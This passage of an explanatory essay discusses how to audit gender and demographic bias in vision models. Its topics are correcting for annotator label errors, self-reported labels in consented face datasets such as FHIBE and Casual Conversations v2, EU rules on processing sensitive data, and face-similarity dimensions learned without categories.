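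An auditor who knows how often annotators make each kind of mistake can correct for it. Suppose they miss a share *n* of a group's real members and wrongly include a share *q* of everyone else. If the group's true share is *s*, its labelled share is

$$\tilde s=s(1-n)+(1-s)q,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{\tilde s-q}{1-n-q}$$

In a search for "CEO", annotators might label 20 of the top 100 people as women. If they miss 5% of women and mislabel 2% of men, as they usually do, the corrected share of women is 0.18/0.93, or 19%. But if the women in these results mostly have short hair and the annotators miss 40% of them, while still mislabeling 2% of men, the corrected share is 0.18/0.58, or 31%. Using the average error rates in that case would move the estimate from 20% to 19%, slightly further from 31%.

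*ProbLog4Fairness* builds error rates like these into a classifier's training, using four probabilities, one for each kind of mistake in each of two groups. The classifier predicts the correct label, and a small logic program computes what the annotators would probably have recorded. Training compares that with the label they did record, so the classifier can learn to predict labels that differ from those in its training data.

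For CelebA's "mouth slightly open" label, training on corrected labels raised the F1 score by about 10%. A method that used the original labels and estimates of their errors achieved part of that gain. It did much better when it accounted for smiling, blur and high cheekbones together than when it accounted for only one. A similar correction for gender labels might have to account for hair, make-up, clothing and age.

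The error rates have to come from somewhere. The method can't reliably learn them together with the classifier, because several combinations would fit the data equally well. *ProbLog4Fairness* suggests estimating them from a small sample with both original and correct labels. To estimate one rate within ε of its true value with confidence γ, a sufficient sample size is

$$n\ge\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\left(\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

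For an error of at most 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, this gives about 184 people. For an error of at most five points, it gives about 738. FACET has 95 people labelled as outside the gender binary, which is too few even for the 10-point limit.

The sample also needs correct labels, so the auditor must first decide what the label should measure. For perceived gender, "correct" might mean the answer from a much larger panel.

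A correction can also look like a failure if the auditor checks it against the old labels. *ProbLog4Fairness* includes a test on students' exam results, with predictions from annotators whom earlier researchers had primed to be biased against boys. Rival methods scored better against those biased predictions, but the paper's method scored better against the real results.

### Asking the people in the pictures

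Meta's Casual Conversations v2 and Sony's FHIBE are two large collections that let people describe themselves. *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (Porgali, Albiero and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's collection, and *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) includes it in tests of four models that handle images, sound and video.

| | Casual Conversations v2 | FHIBE |
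|---|---|---|
| Contents | 26,467 videos | 10,318 photographs |
| People | 5,567 | 1,981 |
| Places | Seven countries, none in Africa or Europe | 81 countries and areas, with 44.7% of pictures from Africa |
| Gender | Self-described, mostly "cis man" or "cis woman" | Pronouns, in six categories |
| Race or origin | No race label, only country and state or region | Ancestry, in five regions and 20 subregions |
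| Age | Self-reported | Self-reported |
| Skin tone | Annotators' judgement, on two scales | Self-reported, in six types |

Both projects paid participants and obtained their consent. In Casual Conversations v2, participants could skip any question about themselves and can withdraw their data at any time. FHIBE required everyone pictured to sign a consent form that explained how Sony would use and share their data, including biometric data. People can withdraw from FHIBE without losing their payment, and Sony promises to replace withdrawn pictures where possible.

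These labels suit tests of misgendering because those tests need people's own accounts of their gender. When Xiang and colleagues asked CLIP to classify FHIBE's pictures by gender, it often misgendered people whose hairstyle didn't match the stereotype for their pronouns, such as people with long hair who use "he". This supports the suspicion that CLIP relies on hair when judging gender, and the evidence doesn't depend on a stranger's guess about anyone in the pictures.

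Self-reported labels are less suitable for auditing the recruitment tool described earlier, because the tool treats applicants according to how they look. FHIBE's builders told checkers not to review pronouns by eye, so the dataset doesn't record how strangers would perceive each person's gender. An auditor could ask strangers to judge gender from the same pictures, then publish the results under both sets of labels and report how often the two differ.

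Someone still has to choose the questions. Sony asked for pronouns instead of gender identity because pronouns are more likely to be public already, but two people who use "she" may describe their gender differently. Sony also asked about ancestry, which isn't the same as race, though participants could choose more than one region.

Self-reports can also be false. FHIBE's vendors paid more for pictures of people who were hard to recruit, which gave others a reason to submit a stranger's photograph. The researchers removed 3,848 suspicious pictures, then checked 400 of the remaining people by hand and found pictures of 14 of them (3.5%) online. They removed those people as a precaution, though finding a picture online doesn't prove fraud.

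Collecting FHIBE's pictures with consent was expensive. Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 pictures and roughly $450,000 for checking, legal work and a data platform, or about $74 per published picture, excluding staff time. The dataset covers 1,234 combinations of age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, with a median of nine pictures each, so few groups are large enough for an auditor to name a feature reliably.

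The Casual Conversations v2 licence may also restrict how an auditor names features. It doesn't allow training on the dataset's labels for age, gender, disability or physical attributes, and Meta's *Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (2023) says the dataset is mainly for assessing models that are already trained. These terms may rule out using the labels to train a concept vector. DeBiasLens's 90% rule only counts how often a unit is active, which looks more like assessment.

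### Who may collect better labels in Europe

European law treats some personal data as especially sensitive, including data about health and racial or ethnic origin, but not data about age or sex. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the EU's AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 and widened the legal basis for using sensitive data to find and correct bias, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

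The new Article 4a permits this only as an exception. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, providers of high-risk systems may use such data when it is "strictly necessary". They must limit its re-use, keep it secure and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Article 4a also covers companies that provide or deploy other AI systems and models.

DLA Piper notes that all the safeguards must be met, and one is that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, couldn't do the job effectively. An auditor studying misgendering has a good argument that synthetic faces wouldn't work, because a generated face has no gender identity for a model to get wrong. The argument is weaker for tests that only need faces people perceive as belonging to different groups, since an image generator can supply those.

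The deletion rule makes re-auditing harder, because a company that deletes its labels after fixing one version of a model can't use them to check the next version or let an outsider repeat the naming step. Researchers who neither provide nor deploy the system would probably need another legal basis, such as the explicit consent sought for FHIBE. So the companies with the clearest permission to collect better labels may often be the ones whose models need auditing.

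### Starting without categories

Andrews and colleagues tried to avoid asking annotators for categories at all. They collected 638,180 odd-one-out judgements on 4,921 faces from 1,645 people, then trained a network to place each face along a set of unnamed dimensions. For faces *i*, *j* and *k*, the model's probability that people choose *k* is

$$P(k)=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}}+e^{s_{ik}}+e^{s_{jk}}}$$

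where *s* is the similarity of a pair. If the first two faces have a similarity of 2, and the third has similarities of 1 and 0.5 to them, the model predicts that 63% of people will choose the third.

In the version that learns individual annotators' habits, the similarity of two faces according to annotator *a* is

$$s_{ij}^{(a)}=\sum_d m_{ad}^2\,w_{id}\,w_{jd}$$

Here *w<sub>id</sub>* is how strongly face *i* shows dimension *d*, and *m<sub>ad</sub>* is how much annotator *a* attends to that dimension, from 0 to 1. An annotator who ignored face width would have an *m<sub>ad</sub>* near zero for that dimension.

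A simpler version that pooled everyone's answers ended up with 22 dimensions. The researchers asked people to describe these dimensions only afterwards, by showing them faces sorted from the highest value to the lowest. The descriptions included many familiar categories, such as "male", "female", "black", "east asian" and "elderly", as well as "wide face" and "balding". Each dimension is a matter of degree, so a face can score somewhat on both "male" and "female", and nobody has to choose between them.

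The categories had also influenced the study before the annotators made any judgements. To get a varied set of faces, Andrews and colleagues sampled from groups defined by other people's labels for gender and age and by a FairFace model's predictions of ethnicity. If the set had contained few older faces, an "elderly" dimension might not have appeared. The annotators were also unevenly distributed across demographic groups. Two dimensions were about smiling and neutral faces, so the annotators didn't always ignore facial expressions as instructed.

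An auditor could run the same faces through CLIP and compare each unit's activity with these dimensions. A strong match would support a claim such as "more active on faces that annotators grouped together in this way", and the auditor could show example faces instead of naming the group. ConceptScope and other methods based on sparse autoencoders also find features before naming them, so an auditor could publish a unit's number, the images that activate it most and the effect of switching it off, without naming it.

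That would be enough for a developer who wants to reproduce an effect, but it wouldn't tell an older applicant whether the model puts older people at a disadvantage, because someone would have to decide who counts as older.
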